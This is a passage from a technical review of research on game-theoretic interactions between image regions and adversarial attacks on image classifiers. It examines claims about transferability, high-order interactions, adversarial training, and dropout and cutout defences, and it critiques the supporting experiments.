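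The formal proofs assume that the loss is exactly quadratic and that the attack takes infinitely many tiny steps, with a total step size of β. A one-step attack of the same total size multiplies every component of the gradient by β, whereas the many-step attack multiplies a component along a direction of curvature λ by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty's.) With β = 1, the factor is 1 in a flat direction and about 3.2 where the curvature is 2. Extra steps therefore favour the directions in which the loss curves most, which increases the total interaction, δᵀHδ in the paper's notation. But that total also includes each unit's interaction with itself, so it measures curvature in single units as well as joint effects.

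To connect interactions with transfer, Zhang and colleagues assume that different networks recognise a class by partly similar features, since otherwise nothing would transfer, and that the most likely wrong class usually differs between networks. If the source network ranks "dog" second for a photograph of a cat, the attack will push the image towards "dog", which may achieve little on a network that ranks "horse" second. If the source network gives several wrong classes about equal probability, the attack has no single class to aim for and mostly weakens "cat", which should work on other networks too.

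Zhang and colleagues prove, for one-step attacks and under a further assumption, that interactions are smaller when predictions among the wrong classes are more balanced. The argument that this balance improves transfer relies on the two assumptions and on the reasoning about cats and dogs, and that reasoning does not involve interactions. Balanced predictions may therefore cause both the better transfer and the smaller interactions, without the smaller interactions contributing to transfer.

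The proofs assume that the perturbation leaves the activation states inside the network more or less unchanged. In a network of ReLU units, which either pass a signal on or block it, this makes the raw scores linear in the perturbation. The curvature that produces interactions then comes entirely from converting the scores into a loss, as with the linear classifier in the previous section, which showed interactions only in its log probability. Under these assumptions, the interactions reflect how the network divides probability among the classes, not its detection of a combination of perturbed patches. The 2020 experiment, however, measured interactions in raw scores, where this source is absent, so the theory doesn't readily explain the correlation found there.

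The 2022 paper concludes that high-order interactions make up most of an attack's effect and transfer less well than low-order ones. The quadratic approximation gives units a and b the same interaction, δ_a·H_ab·δ_b, in every context and therefore at every order, so any difference between orders must come from the terms it drops. The transfer result may not be general. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), which measures interactions between image regions, reports that for ResNet-18 the adversarial images with high average interactions transfer better as the order increases.

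### Tests of the penalty by other groups

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the penalty experiments with different starting points or randomly sampled grids, and the gains were stable. The transfer success rate from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7%, with a spread of less than one percentage point in each figure. The penalized attack therefore transfers better than plain PGD. It is less certain that smaller interactions are the reason, because the penalty also changes the attack in another way.

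Subtracting the average interaction from the loss adds the terms v(Ω∖{i}) and v({i}), which are the utility of the perturbation with one unit missing and of one unit alone. This suggests that the attack also favors perturbations that still work when parts of them are missing. In practice, the program estimates these terms by dropping random patches of the perturbation and combining the gradients from many such versions, which takes far more computation per step than plain PGD.

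In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the interaction penalty from that of dropping and averaging. Their control attack dropped patches in the same way and calculated the same number of gradients per step, but had no interaction penalty. They ran both attacks for 100 steps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an epsilon of 8/255, using each of ten networks in turn as the source and the others as targets. Averaged over all the sources, the control reduced the targets' accuracy more than the penalised attack did. Li and colleagues concluded that the dropping and averaging were probably the most effective part of the method. They reached the same conclusion about two other transfer attacks, so the problem is not limited to interactions.

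The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues also found almost no benefit. It compared the penalised attack with the ordinary momentum attack, running both on ResNet-50 for ten steps. The success rates with and without the penalty were 59.4% and 57.9% on VGG-16, 36.2% and 37.4% on Inception-v3, and 28.1% for both on the transformer Swin. Ten steps may be too few for the penalty to have its full effect, since the original experiments used 100 and reported each attack at its best point along the way. This limitation doesn't apply to the test by Li and colleagues, which ran for 100 steps and gave the penalised attack at least as much computation as the attack it was compared with.

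Neither result contradicts the correlation reported in 2020. Dropping patches during an attack should itself reduce interactions, because it favours perturbations in which no unit depends heavily on the rest. Many kinds of transferable perturbation may therefore have small interactions without those interactions causing the transfer. The best evidence for a causal role was the advantage of the interaction penalty, which disappeared once the comparison was equal.

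## Which interactions an attack changes, 2021 and 2022

In the work on transfer, the players were parts of the perturbation. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) returned to using regions of the image as players, and compared the interactions between regions in a photograph with those in its adversarial version. They write in *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, that attacks "mainly affect high-order interactions". Most of the later work on interactions and robustness starts from this claim.

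### Dividing the damage by order

Let D(S) be the damage an attack does when only the regions in S are visible, meaning the masked score v(S) of the clean image minus that of the attacked image. Applying the decomposition of the score to both images and subtracting gives

D(N) = Σ over i of D({i}) + Σ over i ≠ j and m of [ (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) ] · ΔI(m)(i, j)

where ΔI(m) is the pair's interaction in the clean image minus its interaction in the attacked one, so a positive value is a fall. There is no term for the empty set, because the two images are identical once the mask covers every region.

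Ren and colleagues drop the first sum as negligible, although it accounts for the attack's entire effect in the 10,000-pixel linear classifier. Without that sum, their method can compare interactions of different orders, but it can't show how much of an attack's damage comes from interactions.

They tested six image networks trained on ImageNet (three ResNets, a wider ResNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies 3D objects from sets of points. The attack was PGD with steps of 2/255 and an epsilon of 32/255, four times the usual limit. Because a stronger attack would change the interactions more on any network, they adjusted each perturbation to have about the same effect. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer, lowered the raw score of the correct class by about 8. A targeted attack,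 which succeeds only with one chosen wrong class, raised that class's score by about 8 relative to the correct class's score. For the photographs, v was the log probability of the correct class.

In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 in clean photographs to −0.059 in attacked ones, while interactions at orders below 0.5n fell only slightly. High-order interactions also fell in the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, where lower orders accounted for more of the change. Ren and colleagues also measured interactions for the log probability of the wrong class, and found that the high-order ones rose under attack.

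A further test on ResNet-18 varied the number of PGD steps. With 32 steps instead of 4, the fall grew from 0.052 to 0.151 at order 0.7n and from 0.227 to 0.609 at order 0.95n, a little under threefold in each case. A stronger attack therefore enlarged the changes at all the high orders by about the same factor and did not concentrate them at the very highest.

Ren and colleagues describe the main result as a decrease in high-order interactions. The value falls from 0.01 for the clean image to −0.059 for the attacked one. Breaking up combinations on which the network relied could account for only the first 0.01 of that fall, which takes the value to zero. The rest is a new, negative interaction. On average, two attacked patches together raise the correct class's score by less, or lower it by more, than the sum of their separate effects.

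### The same changes with their weights

The figure of −0.059 is unweighted, and the weight at order 0.95n is only about a twentieth of the weight at order 0. Ren and colleagues report the size of the change in ResNet-18 at eleven orders from 0.1n to 0.95n, each as a share of the total across all eleven. Order 0.95n accounts for 38.3% of that total, and the five orders up to 0.5n together account for 5.1%. But four of the eleven orders are at 0.8n or above, so the total also overrepresents the top of the range.

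Interpolating between the eleven orders corrects for their uneven spacing. Multiplying each value by its weight then gives its contribution to the damage. This calculation assumes that the interactions fell at all eleven orders.

| Range of orders | Share of the unweighted change | Share of the weighted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1n to 0.5n | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5n to 0.8n | 33% | 48% |
| 0.8n to 0.95n | 59% | 29% |

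About three quarters of the weighted change still comes from orders above 0.5n, so the claim holds if "high" means the upper half of the orders, but not if it means contexts that cover nearly the whole picture. A single order at 0.95n contributes slightly less damage than one at 0.7n, where almost a third of the picture is masked. The orders that "barely moved" contribute nearly a quarter of the weighted change. Ren and colleagues also plot the weighted changes and conclude that attacks on standard networks mainly affect high orders, which fits the upper-half meaning.

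The absolute sizes are harder to accept. Each order m contributes n − 1 − m times its average fall across all pairs, which at order 0.95n is 12 × 0.069, or about 0.8. Filling in the other orders from the published shares gives a total of about 120, which should roughly match the drop in the log probability. Yet the raw score of the correct class fell by only 8. For the log probability to fall by 120, a wrong class would have to end more than 100 points above the correct class's original score, which is implausible for an attack of this strength. The sum could otherwise balance only if the single-region terms were huge and negative, but Ren and colleagues dropped those terms because they were small.

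The choice of pairs might explain the mismatch. Deng and colleagues sampled only pairs of nearby patches, which make up less than a tenth of all pairs. If Ren and colleagues also sampled nearby pairs, and distant patches hardly interact, the true total would be about 12 or less instead of 120, which is believable. But they describe their pairs only as randomly sampled, so it seems safer to rely on the shape of their curve than on its height.

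### An independent study of four networks

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera of Chiba University, who were outside Zhang's group, made a similar measurement in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022). They compared correctly classified photographs with misclassified images that were clean, adversarial or corrupted. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. Using sets of fifty ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 16 by 16 grid, they measured interactions between pairs of patches within two patches of each other, computed from the log odds of the correct class.

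Sumiyasu and colleagues plotted the median and interquartile range of Δv(i, j, S) over all sampled pairs, contexts and images, rather than the average. They also kept the signs, which mattered because on clean images the absolute values follow much the same curve in all four networks, large at low and high orders and small in between, but the signed values differ between networks.

The adversarial images came from an iterative attack much like PGD, with an epsilon of 16/255. In ResNet-18, the interactions became strongly negative from about order 0.8n upwards, which agrees with Ren and colleagues. AlexNet behaved the same way. In Swin-T, the median moved only slightly below zero, and from the middle orders upwards, the middle half of the values spanned positive and negative values almost evenly. DeiT-Ti resembled Swin-T.

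Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust. Their own attack results make that doubtful at the epsilon they used. On 1,000 correctly classified images per network, the attack had these success rates:

| Epsilon | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1/255 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 99.3% |
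| 4/255 and 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

Swin-T is harder to fool only at very small epsilons. At 16/255, where the study measured interactions, the attack fooled both networks every time, so it defeated Swin-T without a large shift in the typical high-order interaction. The drop in Swin-T's log odds must appear somewhere in the decomposition, perhaps in the single-region terms or in a minority of pairs and contexts that the median does not reflect. The total drop may also have been smaller than the other network's. Unlike Ren and colleagues' study, this one did not match the attacks for strength, and two successful attacks can lower the log odds by very different amounts.

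The high-order shift seems specific to attacks, since ordinary mistakes on clean photographs didn't come with a consistent change in interactions, at least in fifty photographs. In ResNet-18, interactions were about the same for photographs the network got wrong as for those it got right. In Swin-T, order-0 interactions were mostly positive for correct answers and leaned negative for errors, but DeiT-Ti showed no clear difference.

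The corrupted images came from the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial fog, noise and similar damage. In misclassified foggy images, interactions were weaker than normal at low orders and stronger at high orders, although the high-order change was smaller than under attack. In Swin-T the difference was clearest at low orders, around 0.05n to 0.1n. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel randomly and independently, produced a similar pattern in every network except AlexNet. High-order interactions can therefore change considerably even when no attacker chose the perturbation.

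In the last experiment, Sumiyasu and colleagues tested how well the adversarial images transferred to other networks. At each order, they split the images at the median of their average interaction and compared how well the two halves fooled those networks. For images made against ResNet-18, the advantage of the half with higher values grew with the order. High-order values in attacked images are mostly negative on this network, so a higher value usually means a weaker negative interaction. For images made against Swin-T, the trend was reversed. The experiment used at most fifty photographs, so each half contained no more than 25 images, and a single image changed its success rate by at least four percentage points. The reversal needs to be tested on a larger sample.

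### Larger contexts contain more of the perturbation

Both studies measure interactions in an attacked image by masking parts of it, which also removes the perturbation in those parts. At order 0, at most two of the 256 patches still carry any perturbation. At order 0.1n, about 11% of them do, and at order 0.95n, about 96%. Low-order interactions therefore describe how the network responds when most of the perturbation has been removed.

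Some defences rely on this effect. In *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network on partly masked images. To classify a new image, they show the network many randomly masked copies and take its most frequent answer. They note that masking three quarters of the pixels leaves only about a quarter of the perturbation. In one test on small colour photographs, their network classified 44.1% of adversarial examples correctly when it saw them whole, and 68.9% when it voted over masked copies.

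Ren and colleagues write that high-order interactions are "conditioned on more contextual perturbations", and they use this, alongside an argument from information theory, to explain why such interactions change more under attack. But it can equally be a reason to doubt the comparison, because the low orders might have changed just as much if every order had faced the same amount of perturbation. This objection follows from the definitions but doesn't seem to have appeared in print, and Deng and colleagues were still citing the original finding as support in December 2025.

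The attack also favours large contexts because PGD computes its gradients on the complete photograph, so it finds the changes that do the most damage when every patch is visible. If the perturbation works poorly on a few patches surrounded by grey, the reason may be that PGD wasn't optimizing for that case.

The curvature identity shows what the measured fall then amounts to. Let D(s) be the mean damage when s random patches of the image are visible. Subtracting the identity for the attacked image from the identity for the clean one gives

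average ΔI(m) = D(m + 2) − 2D(m + 1) + D(m)

D(0) is zero, and D(n) is the full damage, which the attacker has made as large as possible. If the damage grew in proportion to the number of visible patches, the average fall would be zero at every order. A fall concentrated at high orders means that the damage accelerates, with each further patch adding more of it than the patch before. (The identity is exact only for an average over all pairs, so it describes the curve of Ren and colleagues only if their sample was representative, and the medians of Sumiyasu and colleagues only loosely.)

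So the growing amount of perturbation can't produce the result on its own. Something must also make the damage accelerate. The network may rely on complex combinations of patches that are easily disrupted, as Ren and colleagues believe. Alternatively, the parts of the perturbation may reinforce one another, or each part may work better in the photograph PGD computed it for than in a mostly grey one.

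The fall in interactions that Ren and colleagues found doesn't seem to come from using log probabilities, which created spurious interactions in a linear classifier earlier. Suppose each of four regions contributed 3 points to the correct class's lead, and an attack lowers each contribution by 4. The lead then drops from −6 to −10 as the regions appear, and the interactions, which were all negative before the attack, rise to almost zero.

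### Separating the image from the perturbation

The published measurements simultaneously change how much of the photograph is visible and how much of it carries perturbation. A control would change one and hold the other fixed.

The simplest version keeps the whole photograph and removes only the perturbation from some patches, as Wang, Ren and colleagues did in 2020 when they studied transfer. An invented example with four regions shows how this separates the explanations. Suppose that when the whole picture is visible, the perturbation on each region lowers the score by 2 regardless of the other perturbations, so the full attack lowers it by 8. Suppose also that masking any one region reduces the effect of each remaining perturbation to 0.5, and masking two or more reduces it to 0.

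As the number of visible regions rises from zero to four, the attack's damage is 0, 0, 0, 1.5 and 8 points. The interactions therefore fall by 0, 1.5 and 5 at orders 0, 1 and 2. No two perturbations interact, because when the whole picture is visible and the number of perturbed regions rises from zero to four, the damage is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The larger falls at higher orders still make this look like an attack on complex combinations. By comparison, a second attack does its 8 points of damage only when all four regions are perturbed.

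| Attack | What the measurement removes | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | Image and perturbation | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Separate effects | Perturbation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint effect | Image and perturbation | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Joint effect | Perturbation only | 0 | 0 | 8 |

With masking, both attacks appear to work mainly through the highest order, and only removing the perturbation by itself tells them apart.

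This control can show whether the parts of a perturbation depend on one another, but not whether combinations of many image patches are more fragile than combinations of few. Testing that requires keeping the amount of perturbation constant while the visible context grows. One way is to perturb only patches i and j, leave the context patches clean, and compare the pair's interaction at each order with its value in the clean image. Two perturbed patches will usually change the score very little, so the experiment would need far more than the 100 contexts per pair used in the existing studies.

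Even then, PGD would have optimized those two patches for the complete photograph. An experimenter could correct for this by masking most of the image first and then running the attack on what remains, with the same epsilon. If the network were just as easy to fool, its use of small contexts would be no safer than its use of large ones, and the low-order interactions would have looked robust only because no attack had targeted them.

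No published study seems to have compared both kinds of removal on the same attacked images and split the results by order. The closest work covers parts of this comparison. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, kept the photograph whole and measured interactions among perturbed pixels in raw scores. They then grouped strongly interacting pixels into components, which did not follow recognisable parts of the picture. One covered a girl's neck, some of her hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. So perturbed pixels do interact in an intact photograph, but this measure can't show at which orders, because it averages over contexts of every size. The approximate formula that Zhang and colleagues derived in 2022 for the same kind of game can't show this either, because it gives a pair the same interaction at every order.

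Experiments on defences give a rough idea of how damage grows with the amount of perturbation, although they measure accuracy, not scores. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then deleted a random share of each perturbation while leaving the original photograph unchanged. Deleting half of the perturbation from a one-step attack hardly helped at epsilons of 4/255 and 8/255. Deleting 80% at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Deleting the perturbation in patches did not help either.

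That is close to what would happen if each pixel's change affected the score separately and the effects added up. Changing a fifth of the pixels by 8 brightness levels should then move the score about as far as changing all of them by 1.6 levels. The complete one-step attack left Niu and colleagues' network with 16.4% accuracy at 1 level and 11% at 2 levels, and the thinned attack left it with 17%. The thinned attack was therefore slightly weaker than addition predicts, but far stronger than it would have been if the perturbation had to be nearly complete to work.

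Ren and colleagues used a multi-step attack, which may behave differently from a one-step attack. Niu and colleagues found that deleting part of a perturbation weakened it more when it came from PGD, a multi-step attack, than when it came from a one-step attack. They attributed this to the larger distortion that one-step attacks cause. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on small colour photographs. For most attacks, they had to delete at least 60% of the perturbation before accuracy improved much. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation by slow optimisation, was more sensitive to deletion, and they suspected that the parts of its perturbation depend more on one another. This would also fit the larger interactions that Wang, Ren and colleagues measured after many steps.

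Comparing types of error in ResNet-18 doesn't settle why high orders change most. Misclassified clean photographs showed no shift. Fog and random noise, which affect every patch but aren't optimised against the network, produced a moderate change at high orders, and the attack produced the largest. This ranking is consistent with high orders changing most because the largest contexts contain the most damage, and more so when an attacker has tuned that damage to the complete picture. It is also consistent with complex combinations being the fragile ones, since in these experiments the contexts that test such combinations always contain the most damage.

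## How the account explains adversarial training and other defenses

If attacks do most of their damage through high-order interactions, those interactions should respond differently in a network that resists attacks. Ren and colleagues repeated their measurements on adversarially trained networks, found more of the damage at lower orders, and proposed an explanation. They then applied the same account to several other defenses.

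### Where the damage falls after adversarial training

In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, order 0.95n accounted for 16.0% of the total change across the eleven orders, down from 38.3% in the standard version, and the five orders up to 0.5n for 27.1%, up from 5.1%. Weighting each order by its contribution to the output, as before, gives these shares of the damage:

| Range of orders | Standard ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
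|---|---|---|
| 0.1n to 0.5n | 23% | 52% |
| 0.5n to 0.8n | 48% | 39% |
| 0.8n to 0.95n | 29% | 9% |

The calculation again assumes that interactions fell at every order, but Ren and colleagues mention a few cases where low-order interactions rose. They also found more low-order damage in a ResNet-50 trained with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the training images, so the shift is not specific to adversarial training.

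These shares show only how the damage is distributed across orders, not its total size. The experiment matched the attacks by their effect on the raw score, so a smaller share at high orders must mean a larger share at other orders. Because adversarially trained networks are harder to fool, they probably received larger perturbations under this matching. A larger perturbation can do noticeable damage even when only a few patches are visible, which might by itself raise the low-order share.

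### Do a pair's interactions agree across contexts?

Ren and colleagues explain the shift with a disentanglement score, which measures how consistently two regions interact as the context changes:

D(m) = average over images and pairs of [ |mean over S of Δv(i, j, S)| / mean over S of |Δv(i, j, S)| ]

where S runs over contexts of m other regions. The numerator is the absolute value of the pair's multi-order interaction I(m). If the interaction has the same sign in every context, the score is 1. If positive and negative values cancel, it is 0. Here are three pairs, each measured in four contexts:

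| Interactions in the four contexts | Absolute mean | Mean absolute value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2, −1, 2, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2, −2, 1, −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The division removes information about strength, so interactions of 0.02 and 0.01 would also score 1. A sampled score usually doesn't reach 0 either. With 100 contexts per pair, interactions that vary randomly around zero would still score about 0.1. Cheng and colleagues use a variant that averages the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing, which gives pairs with strong interactions more influence.

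The adversarially trained networks had higher scores than the standard ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues take a high score to mean that an interaction is specific to one class, and they argue that networks build global patterns out of local ones. In their example, the low-order interactions in a peacock photo represent the bird's body and the green garden. If these consistently support "peacock", an attacker who wants the network to answer "bicycle" can't easily build a global bicycle pattern from them. The attacker has to change the local patterns, so more of the damage appears at low orders.

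This argument depends on interactions being specific to a class, but the score doesn't quite measure that because it uses the output for only one class. A wing and a patch of sky might consistently raise the probability of both "bird" and "aeroplane" at the expense of every other class, and their interaction would score 1 for each. To test for specificity, one would have to compare the interaction across classes.

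A high score could also mean that the context matters little. In a model made only of two-region patterns, no context can change a pair's interaction, so every interacting pair scores 1 at every order. Some independent evidence suggests that adversarial training simplifies networks. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found smoother filters in two of three adversarially trained networks, and units that responded to fewer kinds of input.

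Cheng and colleagues also obtained higher scores without adversarial training by widening a network's layers or enlarging its filters. Attacking those networks would show whether a higher score alone makes a network more robust. Another way to test the account is to suppress high-order interactions during training, as Deng and colleagues later did.

### Local parts or global shape

Ren and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mostly teaches a network local shapes. They present this as a correction to earlier work, including Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which concluded that adversarially trained networks rely more on global structures such as an object's outline.

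Zhang and Zhu, who were not in Quanshi Zhang's group, cut each test image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. This keeps most of the texture but destroys the overall shape. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, they also tested a control network that was trained normally but left underfitted, so that its accuracy was about as low. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. The last three columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network still classified correctly after shuffling.

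| Training | Clean accuracy | 2 × 2 pieces | 4 × 4 pieces | 8 × 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, epsilon 1/255 | 79.1% | 78.1% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, epsilon 8/255 | 66.4% | 58.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% |

With 4 × 4 pieces, the gap between the standard network and the most strongly adversarially trained one is 31 points. The underfitted control accounts for 18 of them, so more than half of the gap may have nothing to do with adversarial training. The remaining 13 points suggest that the adversarially trained network depends more on shape, and other tests support this. When Zhang and Zhu pushed every pixel towards its darkest or brightest value, which removes texture but keeps contours, the standard network recognised 20.0% of the images and the adversarially trained one 51.9%.

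But shuffling doesn't separate local shapes from global ones. A 4 × 4 grid divides an image 224 pixels wide into pieces 56 pixels wide, and the cuts can go through a head or a wheel. A network that recognised birds by their heads alone would also do badly on these images, so the results fit both conclusions.

The correction by Ren and colleagues also has a gap, because a low-order interaction doesn't have to cover a small area. Two patches in opposite corners of an image can interact at order 0. The link between order and area comes largely from heat maps by Cheng and colleagues, in which the contexts behind strong low-order interactions mostly showed local edges, colours and textures. They also found that a network trained to tell whole bird heads from partial ones encoded more high-order interactions than one trained only to tell whether an image contained a bird head. This supports a link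 between high orders and whole objects, but it doesn't show that low-order interactions are always local.

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet, using images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When the networks named one of the two animals, the adversarially trained ones chose the shape 67% of the time and the standard ones 25%. Yet in GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and added 34% more texture detectors, while reducing object detectors by 20% and detectors for parts of objects by 26%. These networks therefore seem to recognise shape by combining simple features, which is closer to the view of Ren and colleagues than the preference for shape alone would suggest.

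A preference for shape can also rise because a network gets worse at using texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using pairs of images made from the same 16 patches. The patches might form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it has to use the arrangement of the patches. Stronger adversarial training increased the preference for shape in the older test but left this score unchanged.

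That is the most direct evidence against the global reading, since it shows no gain in recognising the overall arrangement. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained network likewise grouped test images mainly by scene rather than by abstract shape, as a standard network did. Adversarial training does seem to change the kind of detail networks are sensitive to. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) reports that most layers of standard networks are more sensitive to unstructured noise, while most layers of adversarially trained ones are more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour or shading around edges.

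Researchers still disagree about how to measure these preferences. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, cite *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) to argue that choosing shape over texture in a conflict doesn't prove that a network relies on shape, and they use shuffling as a complementary test. They also gave a network a stronger preference for shape without adversarial training, by having it imitate a network trained on data from a camera that records only changes in brightness. It did better than the ordinary network under PGD, though they claim this only for an epsilon of up to 1/255. On present evidence, adversarially trained networks probably rely more on smooth, fairly simple pieces of shape than on the whole outline. None of these later tests measured the order of interactions, so they give more support for calling these features local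 than for calling them low-order.

### Detection, recovery, rank and frequency

One existing method detects adversarial examples from attribution scores. It masks one region of the image at a time and records how much the output falls. Ren and colleagues show that this fall includes interactions of every order:

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ over m from 0 to n − 2 of [ average over j of I(m)(i, j) ]

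Attribution scores give all orders equal weight, whereas the decomposition of the whole output gives the highest orders very little. Attribution scores should therefore be unusually sensitive to changes at high orders. That makes the explanation plausible, but it is based on the algebra, not on a new detection experiment. Ren and colleagues also stress that no version of the score with a smaller context includes the highest order. With 256 regions, that order is only one of 255 terms.

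Recovery means running an attack in reverse, changing an adversarial image to make the correct label more likely. Ren and colleagues used the original attack's settings (an epsilon of 16/255 and ten steps) and measured the average Euclidean distance from the original photograph before and after the reversal. The reversal increased this distance from 9.72 to 13.57 for the standard ResNet-18 but reduced it from 18.69 to 11.45 for the adversarially trained version. They attribute the reduction to low-order interactions, which depend less on the rest of the image and should be easier to restore.

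A two-class linear classifier has no interactions, but it would still recover perfectly because its gradient is the same everywhere, so the reversed attack retraces its path. Good recovery may therefore only mean that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The reversed attack also needs the correct label, so it can't serve as a defense on its own.

The rank of an image is the number of simple layers of horizontal and vertical variation needed to reproduce it, and reducing the rank removes fine detail. When Ren and colleagues reduced images to a quarter of their full rank, high-order interactions rose much more in adversarial images than in clean ones. They infer that high-order interactions are a more fundamental difference between adversarial and clean images than rank is. But removing fine detail also removes part of the perturbation, so the interactions that the attack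 lowered would rise again regardless of what caused the original error.

They make a similar claim about frequency. For each measure, they divided the variance between clean and adversarial images by the variance within each group, and found that high-order interactions separated the two groups better than the strength of any frequency did. This comparison favours interactions because they are computed from the network's output for the correct class, which the attack is designed to lower. The frequency measure is computed from the image alone, where a faint perturbation is small compared with the differences between photographs. The probability of the correct class might separate the groups just as well without explaining why the network is vulnerable.

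The adversarially trained network does rely more on low frequencies than the standard one. When Zhang and Zhu kept only the low frequencies of the Caltech-256 images, the adversarially trained network still recognised 71.1% of the images it had classified correctly before filtering, while the standard network recognised 15.8% of its own. With only the high frequencies, the adversarially trained network recognised 3.6% and the standard network 16.5%. An account of adversarial training based on interactions would have to explain this difference too.

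### Removing pixels from adversarial images

Cutout masks a random square of each image during training. Ren and colleagues compare it to input dropout, which removes random pixels, and argue that both work by removing high-order interactions. Their formula for dropout follows from the decomposition of the score. If dropout removes a share α of the n regions, k = (1 − α)n remain, and the numerator in the weight of order m falls from n − 1 − m to k − 1 − m, or to zero if m is k − 1 or higher.

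With 256 regions and a dropout rate of 30%, 179 regions remain, so dropout eliminates every order from 178 up. But it also reduces the weight of order 0 by 30% and that of order 128 by 61%, so it is much less selective than the argument suggests. The formula, applied to the earlier measurements on the standard ResNet-18, implies that dropout would remove about four fifths of the damage. About two fifths of that reduction would come from orders that it weakens but does not eliminate.

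To test the idea, Ren and colleagues used PGD to attack ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, then removed pixels from the adversarial images. They filled each removed pixel with the average of its neighbours. For cutout, they masked a square covering a quarter of the image. The table shows how many of the adversarial images the network then classified correctly.

| Network | Cutout, 25% | Dropout, 10% | Dropout, 20% | Dropout, 30% |
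|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92% | 22.46% | 33.78% | 39.18% |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65% | 24.65% | 39.25% | 45.74% |

They conclude that removing high-order interactions is a more essential defense mechanism than cutout. Yet their own theory doesn't predict the gap. The highest order left depends only on how many pixels remain, not on where they are, so masking a 25% square removes the same top orders as dropping 25% of the pixels at random. If order were all that mattered, cutout on the standard ResNet-18 should have restored between 35.55% and 44.14% of the labels instead of 7.12%. It also worked better on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones, although high orders carry less of the damage there. (The experiment applied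 cutout to finished adversarial images, so it says little about cutout's normal use in training.)

The results may have a simpler explanation. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many of the adversarial images were probably just barely across the decision boundary. Almost any change could then disturb the perturbation enough to restore the correct label, regardless of which orders of interaction it affected.

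This can happen without any interactions, as in the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points and the attacker shifts the lead by 2.1, so the correct class ends up 0.1 behind. Dropout then replaces 30% of the pixels with the average of their neighbours. In a smooth image, this preserves most of the evidence for the correct class, while the neighbours' perturbations have mixed signs and largely cancel. If they cancel completely, the attack's effect falls to 1.47 and the correct class leads again by about 0.53. Cutout, which covers a quarter of the image with a grey square, removes a quarter of both the evidence and the attack, so the lead becomes 1.5 − 1.575 = −0.075 and the answer stays wrong. This matches most of the experiment's results, in which dropout restored the label and cutout didn't.

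If the attacker had instead continued until the shift reached 5, the same dropout would have left 3.5 of it, and the answer would still be wrong. This fits the earlier finding by Niu and colleagues that deleting half of a one-step perturbation hardly helped. The crops and colour shifts tested by Crawford and colleagues show that small changes can also undo a fragile attack without specifically targeting high-order interactions.

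The attack was also not adapted to the dropout. An attacker who expected it could average gradients over many copies of the image with different pixels missing, much as Li and colleagues did with missing patches when they studied transfer. The 44.14% is therefore a recovery rate against an attacker who did not expect the dropout, not robust accuracy. Repeating the test with attacks of a fixed strength, and with a control that adds faint random noise instead of removing pixels, would show whether removing high orders helps by itself.

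## Training networks to avoid high-order interactions, 2022 to 2025

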